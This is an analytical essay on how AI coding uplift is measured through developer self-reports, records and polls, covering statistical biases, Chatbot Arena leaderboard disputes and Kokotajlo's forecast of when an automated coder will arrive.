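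Suppose a conversation takes 12 minutes and Claude guesses that the task would have taken an hour without AI. The time saving is 80%, an uplift of 5×. If the user then spends 18 minutes checking and correcting the answer, the task has taken 30 minutes in total and the uplift is 2×. If she is also faster than the professional that Claude imagined, and would have needed only 40 minutes without AI, the uplift is 1.33×.

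Anthropic tested Claude's time estimates in two ways. Different wordings of the question produced very similar estimates, with correlations of 0.89 to 0.93, but as with METR's survey, this shows consistency rather than accuracy. The other test used 1,000 software tasks for which developers had recorded the actual time. Claude saw only each task's title and description, and its estimates had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the actual times, compared with 0.50 for the developers' own estimates. It tended to overestimate short tasks and underestimate long ones. The test suggests that Claude can roughly sort tasks by length, which is useful for comparing them. But the correlation could be high even if every estimate were twice as long as it should be, and that error would double the estimated uplift.

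METR's study of seven staff members faced the same difficulty with longer records. It covered 5,305 Claude Code sessions, and GPT-5, another company's model, estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the successful work. METR compared 34 of these estimates with estimates by its staff. The two sets correlated strongly (0.83 on a logarithmic scale), though the model's estimate was longer in most cases. The staff were also guessing, so the comparison cannot reveal errors that they and the model share.

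Several staff also estimated their own time savings on some of those days. Every estimate was lower than the figure from the records, usually by more than chance would explain. A figure from records is therefore not necessarily more cautious than a person's own report. METR measured time with AI by counting ten-minute periods in which the user typed something, so it may also have missed time that users spent reading the results without typing.

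### What records leave out

Records of output provide little information about quality. At the company He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests that undid earlier changes did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden increase in serious mistakes. But hard-to-maintain code could take years to cause trouble, and some defects never lead anyone to undo a change.

A lot of work also leaves no record. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) reports that 61% of pull requests written by AI agents in the popular projects it covers had no recorded review. Some maintainers may have read the code carefully without leaving a comment. Design discussions, mentoring and decisions to abandon a bad idea are similarly easy to miss, and counting output makes such a decision look like wasted time.

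Measures can also lose their meaning when people are rewarded for scoring well on them, a problem known as Goodhart's law. Anthropic says it does not reward staff for lines of code, which makes deliberate padding less likely. At the company that wanted to double its pull requests, developers seem to have done real work to reach the target, but the pull request count did not show that human review was disappearing.

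Self-reports can supply some of what records lack, especially if people answer about particular pieces of work. An employer could pick twenty changes at random from those an engineer merged last month and ask her how long each would have taken without AI and whether she would have made it at all. Asking about each change on the list would keep her from thinking only of the tasks where AI had helped most.

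METR tried something similar with eight pull requests by one staff member. About three and a half of them were work that person would not have done without AI, and these made up 47% of the estimated time all eight would have taken without it. If the records suggested a 4× speedup and the extra work was worth nothing, the uplift in value would be 53% of that, or about 2.1×. The person chose to do the extra work, so it was probably worth something, and the uplift in value would likely be between 2.1× and 4×. Neither the session records nor a general question about productivity could have given that range.

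Agreement between a record and a self-report is less informative when the same thing could have inflated both. If Claude writes needlessly long code, Anthropic's count of lines will rise, and engineers may also feel more productive because they see so much code. A count of finished features is a better check on their reports because long code does not raise it. If engineers report being twice as productive but the number of features has barely changed, their employer should ask reviewers how much work is awaiting review before deciding that the engineers are wrong.

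## What combining many reports removes and what it leaves

Many employers lack the records to check their engineers' answers, and the obvious alternative is to ask more engineers. This helps more when the respondents make different mistakes than when they make the same ones.

### The error of an average

People who misjudge their uplift tend to be wrong by a factor, such as reporting twice the truth, rather than by a fixed amount. Logarithms turn such factors into sums, so we can write each report as the truth plus two errors:

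log(report) = log(true uplift) + b + e

Here b is the bias that all respondents share, and e is one person's own error, which is zero on average. When we average the logs of n reports, b stays the same while the personal errors partly cancel. We write σ for the typical size of a personal error and ρ for the correlation between any two people's errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if everyone makes the same error.

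The variance of the sum of the personal errors is nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ², with one term for each person and one for each ordered pair of people. Averaging divides this by n². Adding the square of the bias gives:

expected squared error = b² + σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

Scott Page of the University of Michigan gives the same result in his lecture slides, with the covariance in place of ρσ². Only the last part, σ²(1 − ρ)/n, shrinks as more people answer.

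Suppose σ is 0.7. Without shared bias, roughly two thirds of people would then give an answer between half and twice the truth, since e^0.7 is about 2. The table shows the typical error of an average, which is the square root of the expected squared error, converted back into a factor. The last two columns assume a shared bias of 1.5×, about the size of the overestimate in METR's first trial.

| People polled | No bias, ρ = 0 | No bias, ρ = 0.2 | Bias of 1.5×, ρ = 0 | Bias of 1.5×, ρ = 0.2 |
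|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.01 | 2.01 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| 18 | 1.18 | 1.41 | 1.55 | 1.70 |
| 130 | 1.06 | 1.37 | 1.51 | 1.67 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 1.37 | 1.50 | 1.67 |

If people's errors are independent and unbiased, averaging reports from 130 people instead of 18 cuts the typical error of the average from 18% to 6%. If the errors have a correlation of just 0.2, adding those people barely helps, because the average can't be more accurate than the average of five people with independent errors (1 ÷ 0.2), however many people answer.

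The poll won't reveal this problem, because analysts usually calculate a margin of error from how much the answers differ, and an error that everyone shares does not make them differ. With 130 people and a correlation of 0.2 between their errors, that calculation would suggest a typical error of about 6%, when the real figure is 37% even without a lasting bias.

A correlated error behaves like a bias that changes from one group to the next, so it helps to poll several groups. In this example, combining reports from fifty people at one company would give a typical error of 38%, while combining reports from five people at each of ten companies would give 14%, if errors at different companies are unrelated. Polling several companies leaves b unchanged, and it only helps with questions about the industry as a whole, because people at nine companies cannot say how much AI helps at a tenth.

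### The diversity prediction theorem

Page is also known for the diversity prediction theorem, which relates the error of a group's average to how much its members disagree:

(average report − truth)² = average of (report − truth)² − average of (report − average report)²

The last term is the group's diversity. Suppose three engineers each have a true uplift of 1.5× but report 1.5×, 2× and 4×, which average 2.5×.

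| Report | Squared distance from the truth (1.5) | Squared distance from the average (2.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | 0 | 1 |
| 2× | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 4× | 6.25 | 2.25 |
| Average | 2.17 | 1.17 |

The average of the reports is off by 1, so its squared error is 1, which equals 2.17 − 1.17. The theorem holds for any set of numbers. It guarantees that the squared error of the average is no larger than the mean squared error of the individual reports, but some reports can still be closer to the truth than the average, as two of the three engineers' reports are here.

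The theorem also doesn't mean that a company should look for more disagreement. Without the engineer who reported 4×, diversity would fall from 1.17 to 0.06, but the average would be 1.75×, much closer to the truth, because her answer added more error than diversity. *Collective Error = Average Individual Error*, a post on the LessWrong forum, describes the theorem as a rearrangement of the usual equation for bias and variance, and objects to using that equation to argue for deferring to the majority.

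Even the guaranteed improvement depends partly on squaring the errors. *The Robustness of the Diversity Prediction Theorem I* (2023) explains that the average beats an answer picked at random under many measures of error, provided they are strictly convex, which means roughly that they penalise large errors more than proportionally. Plain distance is not strictly convex. By that measure the three engineers are wrong by 0, 0.5 and 2.5, or 1 on average, and their average report is also wrong by 1, because no low guesses offset the high ones.

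### Why colleagues make the same mistakes

People who work together often base their estimates on the same evidence. They watch the same demonstration of a new model, read about the same successes in a Slack channel, and may own shares in the same company. METR's staff all knew about the perception gap, so shared caution could explain their low answers.

Suppose five engineers would privately report 1.2×, 1.4×, 1.5×, 1.6× and 1.8×, and the true figure is 1.5×. Before they answer, their manager posts that AI makes her three times as productive, and each of them moves halfway towards her figure. Their answers now range from 2.1× to 2.4× and average 2.25×. They agree more closely than before, but their average, which would have been correct, is now 50% too high.

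In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) tested how much people change their estimates when they see other people's. They divided 144 students in Zurich into groups of twelve and asked them six factual questions, such as how many murders were registered in Switzerland in 2006. The students sat in separate cubicles, answered each question five times and earned money for answers close to the truth. Between rounds, they saw the group's average on two of the questions, everyone's individual answers on another two, and nothing on the other two.

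Seeing other answers made the students' estimates much less diverse but did not significantly reduce the error of the group's average. The estimates also shifted so that the truth lay closer to the edge of their range than to the middle, which would have made someone consulting the group more likely to look for the truth in the wrong range. The students nevertheless became more confident. They had seen only numbers and had no reason to please anyone, whereas colleagues can also persuade each other and may want to agree with their manager.

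Discussion can also make a group more accurate. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants, including the one in Zurich. Groups were more likely to improve after exchanging estimates when a few members had started with extremely high ones. Those few estimates dominate a plain average, and discussion can reduce their influence.

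Reports of uplift often have this shape, so discussion might improve their plain average. But an analyst can also limit the influence of extreme answers by using a different average, without letting respondents influence each other. Exchanging estimates is unlikely to remove an error that most people share. *Crowd control* (Jayles, Sire and Kurvers, 2021) notes that in earlier research, sharing randomly chosen estimates did not reduce people's tendency to underestimate large quantities.

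A company should therefore collect answers privately before employees discuss them. If it wants the benefits of discussion, it can ask again afterwards and publish both results.

### Which average to use

Most of the Zurich students' answers were too low, but a few were far too high, and the three common averages gave very different results.

| Question | Truth | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Median |
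|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inhabitants per square kilometre of Switzerland | 184 | 2,644 | 132 | 130 |
| Length of the Swiss-Italian border (km) | 734 | 1,959 | 338 | 300 |
| New immigrants to Zurich | 10,067 | 26,773 | 8,178 | 10,000 |
| Assaults in Switzerland in 2006 | 9,272 | 135,051 | 6,039 | 4,000 |

Lorenz and colleagues found that the arithmetic mean was closer to the truth than an individual's first answer in only 21% of cases. When they used the geometric mean instead, the figure rose to 77%. But the geometric mean and the median were both too low on all six questions. These measures reduced the influence of a few very high answers but could not correct the majority's underestimates.

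Reports of uplift are less extreme, but the choice of average still matters. Suppose the true uplift is 2×, personal errors follow a bell curve on the log scale with σ = 0.7, and there is no shared bias. As more people answer, the geometric mean and the median approach 2×, but the arithmetic mean approaches 2.56×. Doubling an answer raises the arithmetic mean more than halving it lowers the mean, so errors that cancel on the log scale leave the arithmetic mean 28% too high. The gap between the mean and the median was about as large in Anthropic's poll about Claude Opus 4.6, although that poll was small.

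METR gives this kind of error as a reason to use the geometric mean for its survey, but notes that the best choice isn't obvious. The argument works if answers differ because people make mistakes, but their true uplifts may differ too. Suppose two engineers used to produce equal amounts, and AI quadruples one's output without changing the other's. Together they now produce 2.5 times as much, which is the arithmetic mean of 1× and 4×. The geometric mean, 2×, would understate the gain. A poll cannot separate mistakes from real differences, so a company should publish the individual answers, or at least more than one average.

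Careless answers affect the median least. If 17 people report 2× and one types 100×, the arithmetic mean is 7.4×, the geometric mean is 2.5× and the median is still 2×. Lorenz and colleagues removed several such answers, including five from a student who seems to have confused metres with kilometres and others that students apparently gave for fun.

### Who answers

Even if everyone who responds is accurate, the average will be too high if the people who gain most from AI are more likely to respond. Suppose a survey goes to 10,000 programmers. AI gives 1,000 of them an uplift of 3× and the other 9,000 an uplift of 1.5×, so the average is 1.65×. If 80 of the first group and 120 of the second reply, the respondents' average is 2.1×. The response rate in this example is 2%, about the same as among the people METR emailed.

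Sending the survey to 100,000 programmers would bring in about 2,000 replies with the same average. In this way, selection turns differences between people into a bias that a larger sample cannot remove. In general:

selection bias = covariance between uplift and the chance of replying ÷ response rate

A low response rate does not cause bias if people's uplift is unrelated to whether they reply, but if the two are related, the bias can be large. In this example, the programmers who gain most are six times as likely to reply as the others. That difference would be impossible if 80% of all 10,000 replied. Even if every programmer with an uplift of 3× were among the 8,000 respondents, the respondents' average uplift would be only 1.69×.

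The bias could also go the other way. The programmers who gain most may be too busy to fill in a questionnaire, and sceptics may be eager to complain.

Analysts can adjust for known differences, for example by giving less weight to software engineers if too many of them replied. But they rarely know which engineers gain most from AI, since they are running the survey to find that out. A better use of money might be to pick a hundred nonrespondents at random, offer them a much larger payment to answer, and compare their reports with those of the people who had already replied.

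### Millions of votes on chatbot answers

Public voting on chatbots shows what remains when noise is very small. On Arena, a website formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, a visitor types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The vote is closer to a vibe check than to an estimate of uplift, and it is easier to make because the visitor can see both answers. According to Arena's *$100M in eight months*, visitors have cast tens of millions of votes.

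Arena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each chatbot a strength and assumes that:

chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(strength of A − strength of B))

After 10,000 votes, chance would typically shift a model's share of wins by only about half a percentage point, but that can still decide a near-tie. Researchers at MIT and IBM found that removing 2 of 57,477 votes changed which of two versions of GPT-4 ranked first, according to The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns*. This is a good reason to ignore small differences at the top, but it does not mean that a few votes could lift a weak model above a strong one.

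Voters' shared preferences are a larger problem, because more votes do not average them out. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang added differences in length and formatting to the equation to estimate their effect separately from each model's strength. Length had the largest effect, and after the adjustment the small models GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially.

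The adjustment may remove too much. A longer answer may win because it explains its reasoning better, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully separate this from a preference for length. Still, Arena can measure each answer's length. A staff poll usually doesn't record comparable influences, such as whether a respondent owns shares or saw last week's demonstration, so its analysts cannot make a similar correction.

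### Choosing which result to publish

Companies can also bias a score by choosing which result to publish. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had tested 27 private variants on Arena before it released Llama 4. When a company tests several variants and publishes only the best score, that score tends to be too high, because chance is likely to have helped the winning variant. A company that polled its staff with five differently worded questions and published only the highest result would create the same bias.

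To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one of their own models. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models scored between them. Arena correctly replied that the difference was within the margin of error, but a company that can publish the higher of two scores benefits from this kind of chance difference.

The two sides disagree more about the size of the benefit. Singh and colleagues simulated a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants, although their paper elsewhere gives about 50 points from 20. Arena objected that the result depends on how much the simulated variants differ, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. It estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

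The margins of error for the two identical copies suggest that chance typically moves a score by about 10 points. The best of 27 identical copies would then score about 20 points too high on average. A gain of 100 points would therefore require variants that really differ in how much voters like them. Arena thinks it is good if testing helps companies find such variants.

This is a reasonable defence if voters prefer the more useful model, but a company can also tune a model to please voters. Meta acknowledged entering a version of Llama 4 optimised for Arena, and the ordinary version did much worse, according to The Decoder's *Popular AI benchmark LMArena allegedly favors large providers, study claims*. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training data from 0 to 70%, its win rate rose from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena questions, but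 the extra data brought little benefit on other tasks. Arena objected that ArenaHard uses an AI judge and 500 fixed questions, so the result may not apply to human votes.

Both sides have an interest in the dispute. Many of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and LMArena (2026) sells evaluations to AI companies, including some it ranks.

Arena has since changed some of its rules. Under its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a model tested anonymously has only a preliminary score until enough people have voted on it after its release. Those new votes correct for luck, because the company chose its variant before seeing them. Singh and colleagues also complained that Arena had removed many models without notice, and it now publishes a list of retired models. But it has not adopted their main proposal, to publish the score of every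 variant, and companies can still test several variants privately and withdraw them.

New ways of collecting votes can also introduce new biases. In March 2026, Arena began turning a tenth of its ordinary chats into comparisons between two models. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model they had been chatting with. Arena added both effects to its equation in May. In June it started a separate ranking of AI agents that relies on users' behaviour, such as whether they download the files an agent produces, rather than on votes alone.

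## When a biased measure still shows the trend

Arena could correct for voters who favoured the left-hand answer because it recorded which answer was on the left. Forecasters who rely on staff polls have no record of how much employees exaggerate. They may not need one if they only want to know how fast uplift is growing, because an error that stays the same between two polls might cancel out, though not all errors do.

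### Kokotajlo's argument

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, used this reasoning in August 2026. Anthropic's staff had reported an uplift of 1.25× with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4× with Claude Mythos Preview seven months later. He thought the staff probably overestimated their uplift, but that the trend would hold "unless the bias has been significantly increasing over time".

He tracks uplift minus one, which we can call the gain. Its doubling time is:

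doubling time = months between polls ÷ log₂(later gain ÷ earlier gain)

The reported gain rose from 0.25 to 3, a factor of 12. Three doublings would multiply it by 8 and four by 16, so a factor of 12 is about 3.6 doublings. Seven months divided by 3.6 is just under 2 months.

Kokotajlo lengthens this to about 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was above the long-term capability trend for Anthropic's models. He replaces its release date with the date when a model on that trend would have reached the same capability score. At 3.5 months each, 3.6 doublings take about 12.5 months, so he in effect treats Mythos Preview as arriving five and a half months early.

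This correction is right if Mythos Preview was a one-off jump, but if it was the start of faster progress, the correction removes some of the growth he is trying to measure. The correction also assumes that uplift depends only on the model's capability, when the software around the model matters too. In November 2025, most of the staff Anthropic polled about Claude Opus 4.5 said they would rather lose that model than Claude Code. A better coding tool could therefore raise uplift without changing the model's score.

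Kokotajlo's own median is 5 months, but he chose a longer figure for his forecast, partly out of deference to Eli Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt, who have the impression that uplift is growing more slowly. His forecast is therefore a compromise between a trend in self-reports and their judgment.

### The forecast that rests on it

Kokotajlo wants to predict the arrival of an "Automated Coder", an AI so good at coding that the leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. He guesses that this means an uplift of 20×, and that the uplift is now 2×. The gain, which is the uplift minus 1, would then have to grow from 1 to 19, or about 4.25 doublings.

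| Doubling time | Months from 2× to 20× | Arrival, counting from August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 8.5 | Spring 2027 |
| 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| 5 months | 21 | May 2028 |
| 7 months | 30 | Early 2029 |

The AI Futures Project's full model sets the threshold at 32× in the median case, which would add less than four months at a doubling time of 5 months. The doubling time matters much more than the threshold. In the full model it shortens as AI takes over more coding tasks, so the model can give earlier dates than this simple calculation. According to a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project update, the version of the model based on uplift gave a median of October 2027, with an 80% range from November 2026 to May 2031.

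An error in the present level changes the forecast even when the trend is right. If Kokotajlo had accepted the staff's 4× as the present uplift, the gain would have started at 3 and, with a doubling time of 5 months, he would have forecast an Automated Coder in 13 months instead of 21. If he had started from 1.04×, which he considers something like a lower bound, the forecast would have been 44 months. Halving the present gain adds one doubling time to the forecast.

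Another reader asked why a speedup would be evidence about whether programmers could be dismissed, since a tool could make people much faster and still be useless without them. The reply was that AI is taking over coding gradually, so uplift shows how close it is to doing all of the work. This is plausible if AI keeps taking over harder tasks at a steady rate. But if a few tasks remain hard to automate for years, uplift will level off below 20×, and earlier trends will not predict this.

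Two other methods, based on AI companies' revenue and on the length of tasks AI can complete, gave Kokotajlo similar dates. He found this encouraging because he had guessed the inputs without working out the results. The agreement is some evidence for his forecast, but he chose the inputs to all three methods, and the forecasters acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

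### Where the 1.25× came from

The earlier figure comes from Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*. Seven researchers tried early versions of the model, and six gave numbers. They estimated gains of 15%, 20%, 20%, 30%, 40% and about 100%, with a median of 25%.

Six answers are very few. If the six were a random sample from a larger group, there would be a 97% chance that the group's median lay between 15% and 100%. Even if the later figure of 4× is exact, using those two values as the starting point gives doubling times of 1.6 and 4.4 months.

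Kokotajlo also compares a median with a geometric mean. The geometric mean of the six answers is 1.35×, which would make the doubling time 2.3 months instead of 2. This mismatch is not serious, because there are still more than three doublings.

Starting from a different survey makes more difference. In August 2025, a month before Sonnet 4.5 came out, 132 Anthropic employees reported an average uplift of 1.5×. From that survey to the Mythos Preview poll, the gain rose from 0.5 to 3 in eight months, a doubling time of 3.1 months. Respondents to the smaller Sonnet 4.5 poll had a newer model but reported half the August gain, so two surveys a month apart differed by as much as one of the doublings Kokotajlo is counting.

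The August survey may also have understated some of the largest gains. Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* offered answers in steps of 20 percentage points, and the highest option was more than 100% extra output in the same time. Someone four times as productive would have ticked the same box as someone 2.1 times as productive. If Anthropic counted everyone in that box as a 100% gain when their gains averaged 200%, the true average gain in August was about 64% rather than 50%, and the doubling time becomes 3.6 months.

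The polls between these dates do not show smooth growth either.

| Period | Reported gain | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| September to November 2025 | 0.25 to 1 | 1 month |
| November 2025 to February 2026 | 1 to 1 | No growth |
| February to April 2026 | 1 to 3 | 1.3 months |

The mean gain fell between November and February, from 220% with Opus 4.5 to 152% with Opus 4.6. The newer model is unlikely to have helped less, so the people who answered, or how they answered, probably changed.

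### Which biases cancel

Suppose employees always report twice their true gain. Reported gains of 0.25 and 3 would then correspond to true gains of 0.125 and 1.5. The later gain is still 12 times the earlier one, so the doubling time is still 2 months. Any constant factor on the gain cancels in this way. This is the case in which Kokotajlo's argument works.

A constant factor on uplift itself does not cancel out of the growth rate. If employees always report 1.2 times their true uplift, the true uplifts were 1.04× and 3.33×. The true gain then rose from 0.042 to 2.33, a factor of 56, and doubled every 1.2 months. If employees instead always add 0.2 to their true uplift, the effect on the growth rate is exactly the same.

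The exaggeration makes growth look slower than it was, which may seem odd. A kitchen scale that reads two kilograms too high has a similar effect. If a puppy grows from 1 kg to 4 kg, the scale shows 3 kg and then 6 kg. The increase of 3 kg is right, but the fourfold growth looks like a doubling. In the September poll, an error of 0.2 would have made up most of the reported gain of 0.25, but in April the same error would have been only a small part of the reported gain of 3.

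The table shows how different errors would change the true doubling time behind the same two reports.

| Error in the reports | True gain, first poll | True gain, later poll | True doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 3 | 2.0 months |
| Gain doubled in both polls | 0.125 | 1.5 | 2.0 months |
| Uplift multiplied by 1.2 in both polls | 0.042 | 2.33 | 1.2 months |
| 0.2 added to uplift in both polls | 0.05 | 2.8 | 1.2 months |
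| Gain accurate at first, later doubled | 0.25 | 1.5 | 2.7 months |
| Gain accurate at first, later tripled | 0.25 | 1 | 3.5 months |
| Gain accurate at first, later six times too high | 0.25 | 0.5 | 7.0 months |

As Kokotajlo says, the true trend is slower than the reported one only if people exaggerate the gain more over time. The exaggeration does not have to grow much to matter, because each time it doubles, it accounts for one of the 3.6 doublings in the reported gain. If it grew twelvefold, the real gain did not grow.

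The same reasoning applies to Kokotajlo's own median, a doubling time of 5 months. At that rate, the true gain would have grown by a factor of about 5.7 over his corrected period of 12.5 months. The reported gain grew by a factor of 12, so the exaggeration would have roughly doubled. Someone who suspects that it did could therefore accept his estimate without relying on anyone else's judgment.

The exaggeration may have grown. In the Redwood Research post on the Mythos Preview poll, Greenblatt guessed that the true uplift was 1.55× for Mythos Preview and about 1.3× for Opus 4.5. The staff's gains (uplift minus 1) of 3 and 1 were about 5.5 and 3.3 times as large as his. By his guesses, the gain doubled in just under six months, compared with about three months in the polls. However, he was guessing at serial labor acceleration, and the employees may have been answering a different question.

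The experiments give reason to doubt that people exaggerate the gain by any constant factor. The programmers in METR's first trial reported a gain of 0.25 when their true gain was −0.16, and no positive factor can turn a loss into a gain. If Anthropic's staff had overestimated their uplift by a factor of 1.5, as those programmers did, their true uplift would have been 0.83× in September, meaning AI was slowing them down, and 2.67× in April. That would still be an improvement, but a gain that starts below zero has no doubling time to extrapolate from.

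Reported uplift may also change less than true uplift does. People in the Copilot experiment and METR's first trial reported similar gains, although the first measured a speedup and the second a slowdown. If staff at AI companies also tend to report a moderate gain whatever happens, their true uplift is growing faster than their reported uplift. This is only weak evidence, because the two trials involved different people and tools, but it shows that correcting for bias does not always lower the estimate of growth.

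### How honest answers drift

The exaggeration can grow even if nobody makes a mistake, as METR's two examples of an engineer who writes documents and pull requests show. Suppose AI lets the engineer write pull requests twice as fast at the first poll and five times as fast at the second, seven months later.

| What she reports | Gain at the first poll | Gain at the second poll | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
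| Uplift on old tasks | 0.33 | 0.67 | 7 months |
| Uplift in value | 0.41 | 1.24 | 4.4 months |
| Uplift on new tasks | 0.50 | 2.00 | 3.5 months |

The gain on new tasks grows fourfold, while the gain in value grows only threefold. A forecaster who wants to know how much more the engineer contributes, but asks how long her current work would have taken without AI, will overestimate the growth. Correcting for overconfidence would not fix this, because her answers are exactly right.

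The gap between the two measures keeps widening as AI improves. In this example, the gain on new tasks is 1.2 times the gain in value when pull requests are twice as fast, 1.6 times when they are five times as fast, and 2.7 times when they are twenty times as fast. The engineer writes more pull requests as they get faster, and each extra one adds less to the value of her day.

METR guesses that respondents to Anthropic's surveys may be comparing how long their new tasks take. If so, this kind of drift accounts for part of the growth in the polls. In the Mythos Preview poll, Anthropic asked about projects that people would have been working on regardless, which should have reduced the drift.

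### Changes in the question and the respondents

Changing a question's wording between surveys can create a false trend. In METR's survey, the same people gave a median of 1.4× on one question about value and 3× on the question about speed. Suppose a company asks the first question in September and the second in April, and AI does not improve in between. The reported gain above 1× will rise from 0.4 to 2, which looks like a doubling every three months.

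Anthropic also changed how it collected the answers. For Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, respondents spent more than two hours testing the model on their own research tasks, took notes, and estimated their uplift. For Mythos Preview, they answered a poll on Slack. METR suspects that people would give lower estimates if they thought for longer. If so, replacing a two-hour exercise with a quick poll would have made the gain appear to grow faster.

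The respondents changed as well. Anthropic recruited the Opus 4.5 group mainly from the 30 people who used Claude Code most. The AI Futures Project describes the Sonnet 4.5 group from September in the same way, but Anthropic's account of that group mentions only a small number of technical staff. If the September group consisted of heavy users, and the April poll reached about 130 employees who were more typical, this change made growth look slower than it was. If the September group was ordinary, the change may have had little effect. The change of respondents could therefore offset some of the effect of the change in procedure, but there is no way to tell how much.

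It is also unclear what the September group was estimating. Four of the seven said most of the boost came from Claude Code, not from the improvement between Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5. This suggests these four counted the whole benefit of their tools. Someone who counted only the newer model's contribution would have given a much lower number.

### Shifting standards

Even if the same people answer the same question, they may come to mean something different by their answers. Researchers who study patients' quality of life call this response shift. For example, a patient who has adapted to an illness may start rating her health as good instead of poor, even though it has not improved.

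Anthropic's August survey asked how much work people could "fully delegate" to Claude, a phrase whose meaning could shift in this way. Anthropic noted that some people might take it to mean tasks that need no checking, and others tasks that need only light oversight. An engineer who starts with the strict meaning could move to the looser one as she comes to trust the model. One employee compared this growing trust to using Google Maps, at first only for unfamiliar routes and later for the daily commute.

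A shift in standards could raise or lower reported uplift. An engineer may report less because she no longer notices help that once impressed her, or more because she has started treating the number of agents she has running as a sign of productivity.

Some shifts in reported uplift reflect a real change in what people can do without AI. Suppose a task takes an engineer three hours with AI and six by hand, an uplift of 2×. A year later it still takes her three hours with AI, but she is out of practice and would need nine by hand. An accurate report of her uplift would now be 3×, and the hours she saves have doubled, but she finishes no more work than before. Some of the employees Anthropic interviewed worried that their deeper skills were fading, so this may already be happening. A forecaster who wants to know how much faster AI research is going should compare her speed with AI to her speed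 before she used it, rather than to how fast she could work without it now.

### Recall and belief in progress

Asking people to recall the previous year keeps the respondents and the wording the same. In Anthropic's August survey, employees reported a gain of 50% and recalled a gain of 20% a year earlier. That is a doubling time of nine months, much longer than the two months between the later polls. Growth may have sped up after August 2025, when better coding agents arrived, but the two methods could also produce different results for the same period.

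A growth rate based on memory is unreliable when the earlier gain was small. If the employees would have reported 30% at the time, rather than the 20% they remember, the doubling time is 16 months instead of nine. People can easily misremember a figure from a year ago by ten percentage points.

People who believe that AI is improving quickly may assume that it must have helped them much less last year, and so underestimate that help and report too much growth. Memory can also cause the opposite error. In Bem and McConnell's experiment, people remembered their earlier opinions as being much like their current ones. An engineer who remembers last year's help from AI in the same way would overestimate it and report too little growth.

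In METR's survey, the median gain people remembered rose from 0.3 in March 2025 to 1 in March 2026, a doubling time of about 7 months. They forecast that it would reach 1.5 a year later, a doubling time of about 20 months.

If the gain kept growing at the rate respondents remembered, uplift would reach 4.3× by March 2027 (a gain of 3.3), but they predicted 2.5×. They may expect AI's benefits to run into bottlenecks, or they may think of uplift as rising by a steady amount, since the increase they remembered (0.7) and the one they predicted (0.5) are similar. They may also have underestimated how much AI helped in 2025 and so exaggerated the growth since then.

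Not everyone assumed progress, since a marked decline in uplift from one date to another was the second most common problem METR flagged in the answers. A company that strictly filtered out such answers would remove the people who saw no progress and then find progress among the rest.

### How the trends compare

The table lists the growth rates these sources imply. The last row uses the formula from Kwa's note on code output at Anthropic, with half of a researcher's time spent on code and "late 2025" taken to mean the fourth quarter.

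| Evidence | Period | Gain | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff polls, Sonnet 4.5 to Mythos Preview | September 2025 to April 2026 | 0.25 to 3 | 2 months |
| August staff survey to Mythos Preview poll | August 2025 to April 2026 | 0.5 to 3 | 3.1 months |
| August staff survey, recalled to current | August 2024 to August 2025 | 0.2 to 0.5 | 9 months |
| METR's survey, recalled to current | March 2025 to March 2026 | 0.3 to 1 | 7 months |
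| METR's survey, current to forecast | March 2026 to March 2027 | 1 to 1.5 | 20 months |
| Greenblatt's guesses | November 2025 to April 2026 | 0.3 to 0.55 | 5.7 months |
| Code output, converted to uplift | Late 2025 to second quarter of 2026 | 0.58 to 1.83 | 3.6 months |

The estimate from code output is the only one that does not depend on how much people think AI helps them, and it is close to Kokotajlo's corrected figure of 3.5 months. It therefore supports his trend better than another poll would. But if the code became longer or less useful between late 2025 and mid-2026, the true growth was slower than the formula in METR's note implies. Growth also slowed during that period. The gain more than doubled between the fourth quarter and the first, then grew by only 30% in the next quarter, a doubling time of eight months.

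These sources describe different people, and METR's respondents mostly did not work at leading AI companies. Even so, all the evidence about the past points to growth, with doubling times from 2 to 9 months. That range is too wide for precise forecasting. With Kokotajlo's other inputs, it would put the arrival of the Automated Coder anywhere from spring 2027 to the second half of 2029.

### How to measure the trend better

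The simplest improvement is to poll the same people each time. Suppose each person misreports the gain by a personal factor, with the same typical error of 0.7 on the log scale that we used for averages. If a company polls 18 people and then a different 18, these errors alone will typically make its estimate of the growth in the gain wrong by a factor of 1.26. If it polls the same 18 people twice, and their errors have a correlation of 0.8 between the two polls, the factor falls to 1.11, because most of each person's error cancels.

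People who lose interest in AI may drop out of such a panel, and those who remain may remember their last answer and feel that they should report progress. The company should therefore add some new people in every round, calculate the trend only from those who answered both times, and compare their latest answers with the newcomers'.

The company should also keep the wording and the length of the exercise the same. If someone thinks of a better question, the company can ask both versions for one round to see how far apart the answers are, then continue with the new one. The answer scale needs plenty of room at the top. Repeating the August 2025 questionnaire with every new model would have kept the wording fixed, but it could not have distinguished 2.1× from 4×.

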